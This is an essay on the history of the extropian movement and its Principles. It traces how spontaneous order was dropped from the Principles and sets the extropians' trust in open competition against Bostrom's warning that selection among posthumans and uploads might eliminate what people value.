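# Extropian trust in spontaneous order and the case for steering posthuman evolution

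## Who were the extropians, and what was the dispute about?

Extropianism was a branch of transhumanism, the view that people can and should use science and technology to overcome human biological limits, especially ageing and death, but also limits on intelligence, mood and bodily form. It developed around a small magazine in southern California at the end of the 1980s. Extropians combined high hopes for technology with libertarian politics. They wanted individuals to improve themselves as they chose, and they expected this to lead to a good future without anyone directing the overall process. From the late 1990s, some transhumanists, including several regulars on the extropians' mailing list, argued that this expectation could prove badly wrong.

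"Extropy" is a word for a system's intelligence, order, vitality and capacity to improve. It plays on entropy, the physicist's measure of disorder, but it is not a physical quantity. The Extropy Institute explained the word as only a metaphor for whatever helps people flourish. In *The Transhumanist Reader*, More and Vita-More (2013) credit Tom W. Bell, one of the magazine's two founders, with coining it. However, Diane Duane had already used it in a 1983 Star Trek novel, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *The Principles of Extropy*.

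### The magazine, the Institute and the list

The other founder was Max More. Born Max O'Connor in Bristol in 1964, he studied philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford and moved to Los Angeles in 1987 for a doctorate in philosophy at the University of Southern California. There he met Bell, who wrote under the name T. O. Morrow. In *The Politics of Transhumanism*, James Hughes describes Bell as another graduate student. They brought out the first issue of *Extropy* in the late summer of 1988. Goertzel (2000), an AI researcher who knew some of the extropians personally, writes in his essay *The Extropian Creed* that the first printing was 50 copies and that the magazine had several thousand subscribers by 1997, when it moved to the web. Seventeen issues had appeared on paper by then.

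Sources disagree about when the Extropy Institute began. More (1997), in *Extropy Institute*, a mission statement he posted to the mailing list, gives 1992, as does the philosopher Nick Bostrom in *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005). The Lifeboat Foundation's article gives 1990. *Extropy Institute Closes*, Reason's notice of the Institute's end in 2006, mentions 17 years, which would mean it began in 1989. I consider 1992 the most reliable date because More gave it only five years later, in the Institute's own name. The earlier dates may well come from treating the magazine and the Institute as one.

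Everyone dates the email list to 1991. The Extro conferences began in 1994, according to the Extropy Institute's own list of them. In one place in his later history, More dates the first to 1995, probably by mistake, because that was the year of the second. The second was held in Santa Monica in June, with Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at MIT, as keynote speaker.

McClellan (1995), in *The Tomorrow People*, a cover story for the London *Observer*, counted about 360 paid-up members and another 500 people on the mailing list. More admitted to him that the Institute was just scraping by. *Extropy Institute information* (More, 1997) lists annual dues of 30 dollars for American members, and at that rate 360 members would have brought in less than 11,000 dollars a year. The third conference, in San Jose in August 1997, drew 165 people.

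Traffic on the list varied widely. Wilson (1994), in *Extropians List Statistics 5/23*, passed on a count from late May and early June of that year showing 24 messages from 21 people, and joked about how quiet the list had become. It was usually busier in the years that followed. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, a recent search tool for the old archive, holds about 130,000 messages from some 2,000 authors over roughly eight years, or about 45 messages a day. The archive starts only in 1996, according to Turing Church's *The extropian roots of cryptoeconomics*, so these totals leave out the list's first five years.

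So there were a few hundred committed members, and perhaps a couple of thousand people ever joined the conversation. Most of the dispute took place on this list. Bostrom later said the quality of postings on the transhumanist lists was varied, "putting it mildly", but he thought the best were well ahead of anything in print on the consequences of future technology. As a participant, he had reason to think well of them. Still, the later sections draw on exchanges that have no counterpart in the journals of the time.

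### Who they were

McClellan met programmers, philosophy graduates, researchers and scientists, and libertarians of various kinds. Goertzel described the vast majority as radical libertarians who wanted to abolish government entirely or nearly so. More, in his 2013 history, says only that many and perhaps most transhumanists of the period leaned broadly libertarian, and according to Reason's notice, the Institute formally adopted no political philosophy. These accounts can be reconciled, because an organisation can leave its members free and still have a recognisable political tone, as the Institute plainly did in early 1997. In an information sheet that March, More offered readers of *Extropy* articles on how to abolish income tax and how to move beyond "centralized, bureaucratic government". By November, he had written a new mission statement that left out the income tax and asked instead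 how to "refine" political and social organisation.

Both texts discuss how "spontaneous order" could help people handle accelerating change. A spontaneous order arises from many agents following rules, without anyone designing the result. Market prices are the usual example. Spontaneous order was also one of the Extropian Principles, the movement's creed.

Besides More and Bell, seven people recur below. Robin Hanson, later an economist at George Mason University, wrote for the magazine about betting markets on disputed ideas and about what would happen to an economy if minds could run on computers. Hal Finney was a programmer and cryptographer who later received the first Bitcoin transaction. He died in 2014, and his body is kept frozen in the hope that future medicine can revive him. Perry Metzger, a computer security specialist, was among the most uncompromising libertarians on the list,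 and CryptoCoinsNews quotes him describing himself as a "Transhumanist Market Anarchist". Eugene Leitl wrote to the list frequently.

Anders Sandberg was a neuroscience student in Sweden. He belonged to a sister group, Aleph, which started as a mailing list and became a formal association in 1996 (Sandberg 1999). Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, was at the London School of Economics in 1998, when he co-founded the World Transhumanist Association. He and Sandberg both later worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Eliezer Yudkowsky was one of the youngest in the group. Goertzel describes him as less interested in life extension or nanotechnology than in building a "seed AI", a program of moderate intelligence that could rewrite its own code to make itself steadily smarter and then solve the other problems for us.

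### How the press saw them

Journalists noticed the extropians early, mostly for their manners. Ed Regis profiled them for *Wired* in October 1994. Max More told Regis he had taken his new surname because it "would be a constant reminder to keep moving forward", a remark quoted in Bostrom's history.

McClellan's long article of March 1995 was headed by a line about "a boundlessly optimistic Californian cult". He spent a wet Sunday in a flat in Culver City, where members were discussing the Institute's finances. A young man who went by Jay Prime Positive explained that once he had transferred his mind to a computer, he would spend most of his time in "dataspace" but keep several bodies and several copies of himself. The group had T-shirts, a greeting ("Upward and Outward!"), a special handshake and a private vocabulary. It also had a plan for a cable news programme without disasters, which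 reminded McClellan of Soviet bulletins on tractor production. Max More proposed private ownership of the oceans and the air as a cure for pollution, and told him that research on self-organising systems favoured "a system without people in the middle telling everybody else what prices to set".

The *Ottawa Citizen* ran an abridged version of McClellan's article the following week, so the membership figures in the two papers come from one reporter. McClellan gave More a fair hearing. He found him calm and oddly persuasive, and remarked that scientists in respectable American laboratories were discussing the same ideas. He also put it to More that the extropians had too much faith in technology, were elitists, and hated the body. More answered that they were testing ideas and knew there might be problems, and that the benefits would eventually trickle down to everyone. McClellan never asked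 what would happen once Jay's copies started competing with everybody else's.

### The terms of the argument

A posthuman is a being descended or made from humans whose capacities far exceed those of any present human. A woman whose doctors had halted her ageing, for example, might keep adding to her memory, skills and intelligence for several hundred years. Bostrom (2003), in the *Transhumanist FAQ*, thinks a long enough healthy life of this kind would probably be enough to make anyone posthuman. He also counts some wholly artificial minds as posthuman, and he warns that the term does not imply that ordinary humans would disappear. No extropian claimed to be posthuman already. Romana Machado, who worked at Apple, told McClellan that for now she was only trying to be "transhuman", the stage between human and posthuman.

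An upload is a mind run on a computer by emulating a particular brain. Nobody has made one from a human brain. Bostrom's history describes three steps: scan the brain in enough detail, reconstruct its network of neurons from the scan and combine this with computational models of each type of neuron, then run the whole structure on a powerful computer. If it worked, the result would have the original person's memories and personality. Transhumanists disagreed about whether it would be conscious and whether the original person would have survived. Uploads matter to the dispute because they are software, so Jay's several copies would cost him little more than the computers to run them on. In a draft he posted to the list, Bostrom (1998) wrote that uploads could reproduce extremely fast, and that resources could therefore quickly run short unless something limited their reproduction.

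*FAQ* (Bostrom, 1998), sent to the list the same day, defines a superintelligence as any intellect that greatly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. An upload running a thousand times faster than a living brain would be a weak superintelligence. A strong one would also be qualitatively smarter. Bostrom remarked that speeding up a dog's brain would never produce a human one. The definition does not require a superintelligence to have any experiences.

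Selection is the change in a population that results when some heritable types multiply or gain resources faster than others. Suppose a population starts with two uploads. One likes copying itself and does so every week, and its copies inherit this preference and do the same. The other prefers not to copy itself. After ten weeks there are 1,024 of the first type and still one of the second. The second type's share has fallen from half the population to less than a thousandth, though nobody attacked it or chose this outcome.

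Fitness is the rate at which a type multiplies or gains resources in a given environment, and it doesn't imply merit. An upload that eagerly copies itself is fitter than one that doesn't as long as computer time is free. If every copy has to pay rent and most can't find work that covers it, the upload that didn't copy itself may be fitter.

Something has intrinsic value if it is good for its own sake and not only as a means to something else. Money is good for what it buys, but most people would say that an enjoyable afternoon with a friend is good even if nothing further comes of it. We can't tell from the eager copier's fitness whether its life contains anything of intrinsic value.

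### The dispute

Both sides wanted posthumans to exist and thought technology might well make them possible. The extropians expected enhanced minds, left free to compete, trade and experiment on themselves, to keep producing progress without anyone directing it. Their critics, of whom Bostrom became the most thorough, replied that what spreads may not be good. The posthumans that multiplied fastest might be those that had given up leisure, friendship or even consciousness, in which case even free and fair competition could end in a world with nothing worth having. To prevent this, Bostrom proposed deliberate global coordination, which to most extropians sounded very much like the central power they had set out to escape.

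## What did the Extropian Principles say, and how did they change?

Max More wrote the Extropian Principles and revised them for more than ten years, often after arguments on the mailing list about single words. Each version was a short list of headings with a few paragraphs under each. Bostrom's later warning that the minds that multiply fastest may not be the ones worth having is relevant to three of the headings: endless expansion, optimism and spontaneous order. By the end of 1998, More had renamed the first two and dropped the third.

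### The lists

More wrote in *Principles of Extropy* (2003) that the principles first took shape in the late 1980s. In August 1996, Hal Finney was rereading old messages and found a version that More had posted in the early days of the mailing list, around 1991. It did not include Intelligent Technology or Spontaneous Order, but it did include Cooperative Diversity, which Finney took to express much the same idea as spontaneous order. Finney did not reproduce the rest.

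More had already published an essay on spontaneous order, "Order Without Orderers", in the magazine in spring 1991. By August 1992 spontaneous order had become a separate principle, as a copy of version 2.01 reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation shows. Walker's *v2.5 vs v3.0* (2000) reproduces version 2.5 from a 1994 multimedia work.

| Version | Date | Principles, in order |
|---|---|---|
| Early list | about 1991 | Included Cooperative Diversity, but not Intelligent Technology or Spontaneous Order |
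| 2.01 | 7 August 1992 | Opened with Boundless Expansion, Self-Transformation, Intelligent Technology, Spontaneous Order |
| 2.5 | by 1994 | Boundless Expansion, Self-Transformation, Dynamic Optimism, Intelligent Technology, Spontaneous Order |
| 2.6 | January 1996 | The same five as in 2.5 |
| 3.0 | October 1998 | Perpetual Progress, Self-Transformation, Practical Optimism, Intelligent Technology, Open Society, Self-Direction, Rational Thinking |
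| 3.11 | 2003 | The same seven as in 3.0 |

Members remembered the five principles of the mid-1990s by their initials, BEST DO IT SO. Two of them, Self-Transformation and Intelligent Technology, hardly changed afterwards. Self-Transformation meant working on one's own body, mind and character, using anything from meditation and drugs to, eventually, computers connected to the brain. Intelligent Technology meant using science to escape limits set by biology, culture and environment.

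### Was endless progress a goal or a prediction?

Under the heading Boundless Expansion, *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1996) called for greater intelligence and wisdom, unlimited lifespans, and for people to overcome political, cultural, biological and psychological barriers to fulfilling themselves. It also called for expansion into the universe, "advancing without end". The principle sets a goal, which may be unwise or out of reach but can't be false. More also called it a goal in *From Human to Posthuman*, where he wrote that the extropian goal was "our own expansion and progress without end".

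The longer text under the heading did contain forecasts. In 1996 More wrote that the future "will bring a graduation from Earth", that longer lives would foster wisdom, and that market prices would prevent any need to slow growth. He later softened some of these claims. In *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1998), he expected life to leave the Earth and wrote that longer lives "may" foster wisdom. By 2003, he wrote only that life was "likely" to leave.

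Other edits went the opposite way. In 1996 he described the coming decades as a time of changes "that we can use" to expand our abilities. In the 1998 and 2003 versions, the changes "will" expand them, "transforming our lives for the better". The later wording is an unqualified prediction, which Bostrom's argument contradicts.

Some members saw the difficulty early. In August 1996, More was looking for a new name for the principle, and Tom Bell's suggestions included "unlimited progress" and "boundless evolution". Eric Watt Forste (1996), in *The Extropian Principles*, liked the first, but warned that opponents would revive their old arguments against Condorcet, the eighteenth-century French philosopher, and the idea of inevitable progress. Forste thought extropians should talk more about the difference between saying that unlimited progress is possible and saying that it is inevitable, because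 he had seen people confuse the two. He disliked "boundless evolution" because biologists use "evolution" without implying that anything gets better. More agreed, and replied that he had briefly considered the word and rejected it.

But he rejected it only as a heading. In the body of the 1996 text he favoured "evolution into ever higher forms", which he changed in 1998 to "ever better forms", and in every version from 1996 to 2003 he wrote of advancing "nature's evolution to new peaks". In *From Human to Posthuman* he wrote that nature itself tends to seek new and more complex structures. Speeding up evolution makes sense if it tends upward, but if it only favours whatever multiplies, speeding it up may bring us sooner to something we wouldn't want.

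The definition of extropy changed too. In 1996 it was a measure of "intelligence, information, energy, vitality, experience, diversity, opportunity, and growth". Lyle Burkhead, a member of the list, asked what units it was measured in. Kurt Rongey, who mostly defended More's principles, conceded that it was perhaps less a definition than a sales pitch for an attitude. In 1998 More replaced "measure" with "extent" and dropped experience, diversity and opportunity. The later wording makes it easier to imagine a world with a great deal of extropy in which nobody feels anything. But More gave no reason for removing "experience", and he may have meant what people learn over a lifetime, not consciousness.

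### Optimism as an attitude and as a forecast

More first published an essay on dynamic optimism in 1990. According to More (1997), in *PHIL/PSYCH*, he completely rewrote it in 1996 for a wider audience. In September 1997, Dan Fabulich reposted the new version for someone who had told the list that she was slowly dying and would be lucky to live another five years. He called it an amazingly good essay and said it was what made extropy great for him.

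The essay opens at a meeting in More's Oxford college in the 1980s, where angry students are planning yet another protest. More decided that the students hardly cared what they were protesting and had made opposing things a way of life. As an alternative he proposed dynamic optimism, which he defined as an active, constructive attitude that helps bring about success by concentrating on opportunities and acting on them. He did not mean the comfortable belief that everything would turn out well. He listed twelve characteristics of dynamic optimists. Five concern how they interpret experience, for example by dwelling on what is enjoyable and not complaining. The other seven concern how they influence events, for example by experimenting and taking responsibility.

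More relied mainly on the psychologist Martin Seligman for evidence. The insurer Met Life had given applicants for sales jobs a questionnaire that measured how optimistically they explained events. Among the regular recruits, the optimists sold 8 percent more than the pessimists in their first year and 31 percent more in their second. The company also hired 129 people who had failed its usual aptitude profile but scored high on optimism. They outsold the regular pessimists by 21 percent in the first year and 57 percent in the second. He cited similar findings for students, sports teams and presidential candidates.

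He distinguished this attitude from a forecast. Expecting life to get better, he wrote, is "a purely factual belief. It is either right or wrong." In his view, calling oneself an optimist also expresses a personal commitment to certain ways of thinking and acting.

A warning about selection can refute the forecast. If competition among posthumans tends to eliminate consciousness, people who expect life to keep getting better are mistaken, however energetic they are. The warning does not refute the attitude, because a person who has it could accept the warning and look for a remedy. More insisted that concentrating on the good side of things "does not mean avoiding warning signals". Someone who took Bostrom's argument seriously and set about organising global coordination would meet most of the twelve criteria.

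Still, More understated how much the attitude depends on the forecast. He also wrote that, given the nature of the world, a realistic person must normally be an optimist. His evidence came largely from cases in which people's efforts could improve their own results, such as an insurance salesman who will probably sell more policies if he keeps trying. But however hard an upload tries to keep its leisure, the uploads that gave theirs up to make more copies will still outnumber it. In 1996 More wrote that attaining our goals "requires only" that we believe in ourselves, work hard and stay willing to revise our strategies, but he deleted "only" in 1998.

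The change of name from "dynamic optimism" was unrelated to this. Fabulich complained that he constantly had to explain what "dynamic" meant, and preferred "critical optimism". More at first wanted to keep the old name as a contrast to "passive". Two days later, More (1998), in *Extropian Principles 3.0*, granted that "dynamic" reminded some people of Charles Atlas, the bodybuilder who sold a course in "dynamic tension". He proposed "practical" because it suggested to him an optimism both active and rational. Geoff Smith saw no need to replace "dynamic". He had never heard the objection outside the list, and thought members were overreacting to the occasional charge that they were a cult.

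### How spontaneous order left the list

More posted version 2.6 to the mailing list on 25 July 1996 because many newer subscribers might never have seen it. He introduced the principles as attitudes that extropians held in common "to various degrees". The next day, in *The Extropian Principles*, Robin Hanson (1996) wondered whether extropians really did share these attitudes. He suggested surveying extropians and a control group about the attitudes More listed, their personality types and other possible predictors, to find out which best predicted who would call themselves extropians. He guessed that members mainly shared technical understanding and a willingness to think carefully about the future.

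More said he would rather broaden the appeal of the ideas. Hanson answered that they had different goals, and that he had no interest in promoting one of More's ideas if most members weren't attracted to it. He wasn't prepared to run the survey by himself. Two days later Hanson said he had trouble grasping why spontaneous order was so central.

Ben Goertzel objected more strongly. He pointed out that the state had also emerged without a designer, and that free markets seemed to drift towards monopoly. Someone on the list had summed up the case for spontaneous order by saying that when things repeatedly reorganise and compete, the result is likely to be good. Goertzel replied that this made sense only if one first defined "good" in some other way and then showed why the arrangements that societies tend to settle into should be good in that sense. He thought some of these arrangements were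 persistent but bad, like a person's delusions, and that it was up to people to guide themselves collectively towards better ones. Goertzel had governments and economies in mind, not competing uploads, but Bostrom's argument later relied on the same distinction between lasting and being good.

In August the discussion moved to what "spontaneous order" meant. Finney said everything short of a miracle is in some sense spontaneous, which would make governments spontaneous orders too. More disagreed. He said a market has ordering rules, namely property rights and prices, and he couldn't see an equivalent in the rise of governments. He added that spontaneous processes could produce results hostile to spontaneous order.

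Sarah Marr suspected More of reserving the term "spontaneous order" for things extropians liked. More denied this and said that not every spontaneous order was good by extropian standards. He also gave a major place to constructed orders, which people design for a purpose. He cited corporations as an example of constructed orders that arise within a market.

On 19 August More announced that he would replace spontaneous order with self-ownership in the list of principles. He said that people were confused about spontaneous order, that most of them couldn't understand it without a background in theory, and that the concept was unclear, since it might suggest that extropians liked all spontaneous orders and everything they produced. The summer's discussion had encouraged him to think about it further, but he had been considering the change for well over a year, so the discussion can't have been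 the whole cause.

Members were still reacting to the news in September, when Hara Ra lamented that spontaneous order was his favourite principle. Jeff Dee, a newcomer, had thought the term referred to complexity and evolution in general, and was surprised that extropians used it mostly for a kind of society. He suggested broadening the term instead of dropping it. Anders Sandberg replied that the social meaning interested most members, or at least produced the most messages. He pointed out that the brain gets its complexity from the interaction of a few hundred growth-regulating substances. Max More agreed that the idea covered brains, evolution and computing as well as economies.

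James Daugherty was glad to see spontaneous order go, because state violence and coercion seemed pretty spontaneous to him too. He proposed self-ownership, apparently unaware that More had already chosen it. Daugherty took the idea from the libertarian writer Murray Rothbard, who used it to argue for a society without any government. More's version was broader. It included personal responsibility, self-esteem, respect for others, independent reasoning, clarity about one's goals, and voluntary relationships, under which he listed free markets and spontaneous order. More told Hara Ra not to worry, because self-ownership "subsumes spontaneous order".

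### Open society and self-direction

More didn't carry out this plan. The first draft of *Extropian Principles 3.0*, which he posted on 4 September 1998, had seven principles, still including spontaneous order and self-ownership (More, 1998). In the section on spontaneous order, he argued for markets and property rights at greater length than before.

Fabulich objected the same day. He favoured capitalism but could imagine a better system replacing it, perhaps a neural network that matched supply to demand without anyone owning anything. Because he couldn't imagine a better system that made no use of spontaneous order, he would have kept spontaneous order as a principle and left capitalism out. He later compared markets to any other technology, arguing that being an extropian shouldn't require belief in markets any more than it required belief in a particular gadget.

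More resisted at first, writing on 10 September that explicit support for markets clearly set extropians apart from other transhumanists and that he didn't want to lose that distinction. Two days later he argued that a market needn't involve money, and promised to revise the principles if central allocation ever turned out to work better. Fabulich replied that More was stretching the word "market", and that markets were one kind of decentralised system, just as squares are one kind of rectangle.

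By 11 October More had changed his mind. J. Maxwell Legg, another member, had been proposing an economy without money, and More wanted the principles to be compatible with it. He still thought markets of some kind were usually the best arrangement, and probably would be for quite a while, but he now cared about ruling out centralised, authoritarian systems that prevented experiment. "A Stalinist transhumanism", he wrote, was not compatible with the principles. He therefore dropped spontaneous order and "any talk of markets as fundamental", and ten days later he announced that Open Society had replaced spontaneous order.

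In 1996 More said he was removing spontaneous order because people found the idea confusing. In 1998 he said it was because he no longer wanted a commitment to markets to be part of being an extropian. He didn't mention in either year the danger that competition might select against what people value. More singled out ten people, including Bostrom, for thanks for their comments on the drafts of version 3.0, but he didn't record what any of them had suggested. The acknowledgement shows only that the two men were in contact over the text.

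Under Open Society, More supported free speech, free action, experiment, the rule of law and the decentralisation of power. People could join strict or hierarchical communities, provided they were free to leave. He wanted many experiments at once, "social parallel processing", rather than a single plan. He had praised the free market repeatedly in 1996, but the body of version 3.0 no longer mentioned it. He also dropped the claim that society was evolving away from democracy towards a network of autonomous agents. But he kept, almost word for word, his sentence denying that any group of experts could understand and control an economy and a society. An extropian could accept version 3.0 without endorsing free markets and still have reason to distrust anyone who offered to steer posthuman evolution.

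Self-ownership became Self-Direction. Fabulich had found "ownership" too political, and More explained that he meant it in a mainly psychological sense. Under the new heading, More asked people to be clear about their values and purposes, to choose among their competing desires, and to decide for themselves how to change and how to stay the same.

Elaine Walker, who had been away from the list, discovered the changes in October 2000 and was dismayed. She had been chanting the old principles to herself for years. "PRACTICAL optimism is not going to get us into space", she wrote. She also complained that spontaneous order had turned into three boring principles. That is not quite right, because Max More had taken much of Self-Direction and the opening of Rational Thinking from the old Self-Transformation principle.

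Version 3.11 kept the seven headings but was milder in tone. In 1998 More had called the forcible suppression of bad ideas more dangerous than the ideas themselves, and in 2003 he wrote that it "can be as dangerous". He no longer described what extropians believe, and told readers they could accept, modify or reject each principle separately. The statement on perpetual progress had ended with expanding into the universe and advancing without end, but now ended with a call for growth without bound "in healthy directions".

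## Why did extropians expect open competition to turn out well?

In *Order Without Orderers*, published in issue 7 of *Extropy*, Max More (1991) argues that people who plan to remake human beings should accept some constraints on how they do it, and that respect for spontaneous order should be one of them. Tom Bell wrote a companion piece for the same issue on law without a state. James Hughes, in *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*, treats the two essays as expressing the magazine's commitment to radical libertarianism. More later took spontaneous order off the list of Extropian Principles, but he didn't take back his argument for it, and he was still referring newcomers to his 1991 essay in 1996.

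More's essay now circulates as a repost on a blog, and the blogger has probably reworded it. The same blog's copy of Bell (1991), *Privately Produced Law*, differs in nearly every sentence from the reprint that the Libertarian Alliance in London published with permission that year. But the copy keeps Bell's arguments, and the repost of More's essay fits the summary he gave the mailing list in September 1996. The repost is therefore a fair guide to More's arguments but a poor one to his exact words.

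### Order without a designer

More took the distinction between constructed and spontaneous orders from the economist Friedrich Hayek. More's examples of constructed orders include cars and paintings, and his examples of spontaneous ones include crystals, living organisms, languages and markets. He allowed that somebody might set up the conditions for a spontaneous order. In a 1964 essay summarised by the OLL, an online library of libertarian texts, Hayek gave language, morals, law, writing and money as examples of spontaneous orders. Many things are a mixture of the two, such as what you do in a month, which depends partly on your plans and partly on whom you happen to meet.

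More's first premise is that a constructed order can be only as complex as its designers can understand and control, while a spontaneous order has no such limit. He thought this was one reason people overlook spontaneous orders. They see no one in charge of the market and call it chaos. A market also has no purpose of its own, which makes it harder to recognise as an order but lets an unlimited number of people pursue their own purposes.

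More's second premise was that this works only if participants follow suitable rules. In a market the basic rule is self-ownership, the right to live, think and choose one's way of life while respecting the same right in others. More regarded all other property rights as extensions of this one. He held that thieves and fraudsters should compensate their victims. He thought a market could survive a good deal of rule-breaking, but that constant coercion, especially interference with money, would eventually produce disorder. He left open whether enforcing the rules requires a state.

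The third premise, which comes from Hayek, is that no planner could know enough to do what the market does. The argument depends mostly on this premise.

### Hayek's argument about knowledge

Hayek (1945) argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that the problem an economy has to solve is how to make good use of what all its members know, "for ends whose relative importance only these individuals know". Finding the best use of resources would be a matter of calculation if one mind knew every resource, every technique and everybody's wants. But each person has only scraps of this knowledge, often incomplete and contradictory.

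Much of the knowledge Hayek had in mind is ordinary. A shipper knows which tramp steamers are about to sail half empty, an estate agent knows which houses have just come up for sale, and a foreman knows that a machine is standing idle. Such facts soon go out of date. They also can't be conveyed to a central office as statistics, because a statistician has to lump together things that differ in quality and location, and those differences may be what matters. Hayek concluded that the "man on the spot" must make the decision. But that person knows little about the rest of the economy, so he needs some way of fitting his plans to everyone else's.

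Prices let people adjust to scarcity without knowing its cause. Hayek gives the example of tin becoming scarcer, either because someone has found a new use for it or because a source of supply has gone. Say the price rises from 10 dollars a kilo to 14. A toymaker for whom a kilo is worth 12 dollars switches to aluminium, while a solder maker for whom it is worth 40 keeps buying tin. The toymaker's switch slightly raises the price of aluminium, so its users start to economise too, and the adjustment spreads to substitutes for the substitutes. Tens of thousands of people end up using less tin, though perhaps only a handful know why.

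Hayek was more cautious about this than some of his admirers. He said the adjustments were probably never perfect, and he denied believing that the system best suited to modern civilisation had grown up by some miracle. People had stumbled on prices without understanding them. Otherwise they might have developed a quite different civilisation, perhaps something like the "state" of the termite ants. He claimed only that nobody had yet designed an alternative that kept certain features even the system's critics valued, especially the freedom to choose one's own pursuits.

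More adds that much useful knowledge is tacit, meaning its owner can't put it into words. A shopkeeper may handle customers in a way she has never noticed. She couldn't report it to a planner, but it still affects what she charges and sells. Governments also revise their figures for output and employment after publishing them, and by then the economy has changed. More thought the planner's task would remain impossible with any amount of computing power.

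That last claim is doubtful for a world of uploads. An upload's knack with customers would be stored in a file, and anyone with access to the file could copy the knack even if neither of them could describe it. Her preferences and her view of local conditions would still change from hour to hour, so Hayek's problem wouldn't disappear. But one of More's reasons for thinking it permanent depends on human brains being hard to read.

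### From planning an economy to planning people

The essay then moves from economics to human enhancement. After decades of failed central planning, More found H. G. Wells's idea of a world planned by scientific experts implausible. He reasoned that if governments plan industry badly, they will also plan people's development badly, and stifle it in the attempt.

He therefore wanted to abolish the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American agency that approves medicines, which he blamed for many thousands of premature deaths a year. He also wanted to repeal restrictions on genetic and neurochemical self-modification and to seek a constitutional right to change oneself. Parents would choose their children's design. The only general restriction would be not to interfere with anyone else's development. People would then try many paths and discover things that a single plan would miss, and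 trade would give them a reason to share what they found. Later, space habitats would let groups try out whole societies.

The argument is convincing for many personal decisions. If a drug sharpens your memory but makes you irritable with your children, you can judge better than any agency whether the exchange is worth it. The argument is less convincing when the relevant facts show up only across large numbers of people. A drug that causes liver failure in one user in five thousand will seem perfectly safe to nearly everyone who takes it. Hayek granted that well-chosen experts might be in the best position to command scientific knowledge of this kind, though he added that somebody would still have to choose the experts. His argument was about a different kind of knowledge, tied to a particular time and place.

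An upload could not tell from its own circumstances whether competition will eventually weed out consciousness, because the answer depends on whole populations over many generations. Ordinary prices do not convey the answer either. Robin Hanson's betting markets, which More recommends in the essay, might help by putting odds on the disappearance of consciousness, although people would have little reason to bet on that outcome because they would be unlikely to enjoy the winnings. Even an accurate forecast would not settle what anyone should do about it.

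So the knowledge argument is strong against an authority that wants to decide what each person should become, but much weaker against a general rule that forbids one particular outcome. More's spontaneous order depends on general rules, and he never thought a legislator needed to know the details of everyone's life to prohibit theft.

### Evolution, cooperation and long lives

More also drew confidence from genetic evolution, which had produced enormously complex organisms with no one directing it. He compared socialists to people who believe in a creator, saying that neither could see how something so intricate could arise without a designer. He suggested that this similarity might explain why so many extropians were both atheists and supporters of the free market.

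He collected examples of spontaneous order from several other fields. In the Game of Life, cells on a grid switch on and off according to a few rules about their neighbours, and lasting patterns appear that no one wrote into the rules. The brain works without a central processor. Mark Miller and Eric Drexler had proposed "agoric" computing, after the Greek word for a marketplace, in which programs would bid against one another for memory and disk space and pay more at busy times. These examples show that order without a designer is common, but not that it benefits anyone.

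His best example is a computer tournament run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, because it concerns how agents treat each other. Axelrod invited people to submit strategies for a repeated game in which each player can cooperate or cheat. The most successful strategy was tit-for-tat, which cooperates on the first move and then copies the other player's last move. More attributed its success to being nice, retaliatory, forgiving and easy to understand. When Axelrod let successful strategies become more common from one round of the simulation to the next, tit-for-tat gradually took over.

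A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose two players get 3 points each when they both cooperate and 1 each when they both cheat, while a player who cheats a cooperator gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. If they meet only once, cheating scores higher whatever the other player does. Now let every pair meet ten times. Two tit-for-tat players score 30 each, and two players who always cheat score 10 each. When a constant cheat meets a tit-for-tat player, the cheat scores 14 and the tit-for-tat player 9. Tit-for-tat still has the higher average score once more than one player in seventeen uses it, because tit-for-tat players score so much when they meet each other.

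The same figures explain More's argument about longevity. Against tit-for-tat, a constant cheat does worse than a cooperator if the chance of meeting again after each encounter is above one half. Axelrod advised enlarging "the shadow of the future", which More expected technology to do by nearly abolishing natural death. People who plan for centuries have little to gain from a fraud that their victims will remember just as long, and computer networks would make it hard to escape a bad reputation by moving to another town. More also thought long-lived people would be much more careful about starting wars.

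This is a reasonable argument for expecting long-lived posthumans to keep their agreements, as long as they keep meeting and each can retaliate against the other. But Axelrod's players were short computer programs that felt no enjoyment when they cooperated. Cooperation spread in the tournament because it earned points, and enjoying it would not have earned more. Posthumans that felt nothing could cooperate just as well.

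### Law without a state

If everything depends on the rules, somebody has to maintain them, and More's libertarian readers didn't want a government to do it. Bell proposed that people buy law as they buy other services. If a builder took your money, did no work and refused to go to court, your legal insurer would pay you and take over the claim. It would then approach the builder's insurer, which could raise his premiums or drop him. Other insurers would hear about it through a credit bureau, and people would be unwilling to deal with an uninsured builder. Bell expected private courts to converge on a basic code against aggression because customers would want one. He also expected private armies to be rare, because war is expensive and a company that can't tax has to charge its customers for it.

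He had evidence that private law can work. Anglo-Saxon villagers formed groups of ten or twelve who paid each other's fines, so each had good reason to watch the others. In the United States, the largest arbitration association received 52,520 cases in 1989, over 36 percent more than in 1980.

But Bell's history also includes a competition between legal systems that ended badly by his own standards. In medieval Europe a serf could appeal to a town court against his master, and a vassal to the king's court against his lord. Over time the royal courts beat nearly all the others. Bell's explanation was that kings could use taxes to offer their services cheaply and could also use force, as Henry II did when he had Archbishop Becket killed over a dispute. Bell argued that a future tyrant would find no capital to seize and would face a protection agency resisting him at every step. He also argued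 that a private ruler who began to tax would have created a state again, so his crimes wouldn't count against private law. That argument doesn't help the people being taxed, though it may be fair to the theory. Bell admitted that nobody could guarantee success.

Other writers sympathetic to spontaneous order saw a difference between markets and law. According to Econlib's *Spontaneous Order*, Norman Barry, whose survey of the tradition is in More's bibliography, pointed out that evolving law has no equivalent of a price system to give people feedback, so it may be less likely to stabilize. The economist Dani Rodrik objected that self-enforcing agreements don't scale up. Bruce Benson, whose research Bell drew on heavily, answered in *Polycentric Governance* (2007) that customary communities don't rely on self-enforcement alone and often bring in third parties. Hanson suggested a compromise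 in *Law as a Regulated Private Good*, in which law is private but a central government deliberately keeps competition open by stopping providers from colluding.

### Serving purposes and selecting them

A market serves the purposes its members already have, while selection changes who the members are and therefore which purposes there are to serve. More presents markets and evolution as two cases of one process, because in both of them order arises from elements that follow rules. But he argues that markets are beneficial because people trade by consent and therefore expect to gain, and evolution doesn't require consent. A hare doesn't agree to be eaten, and being part of an intricate order with foxes doesn't make this any better for the hare.

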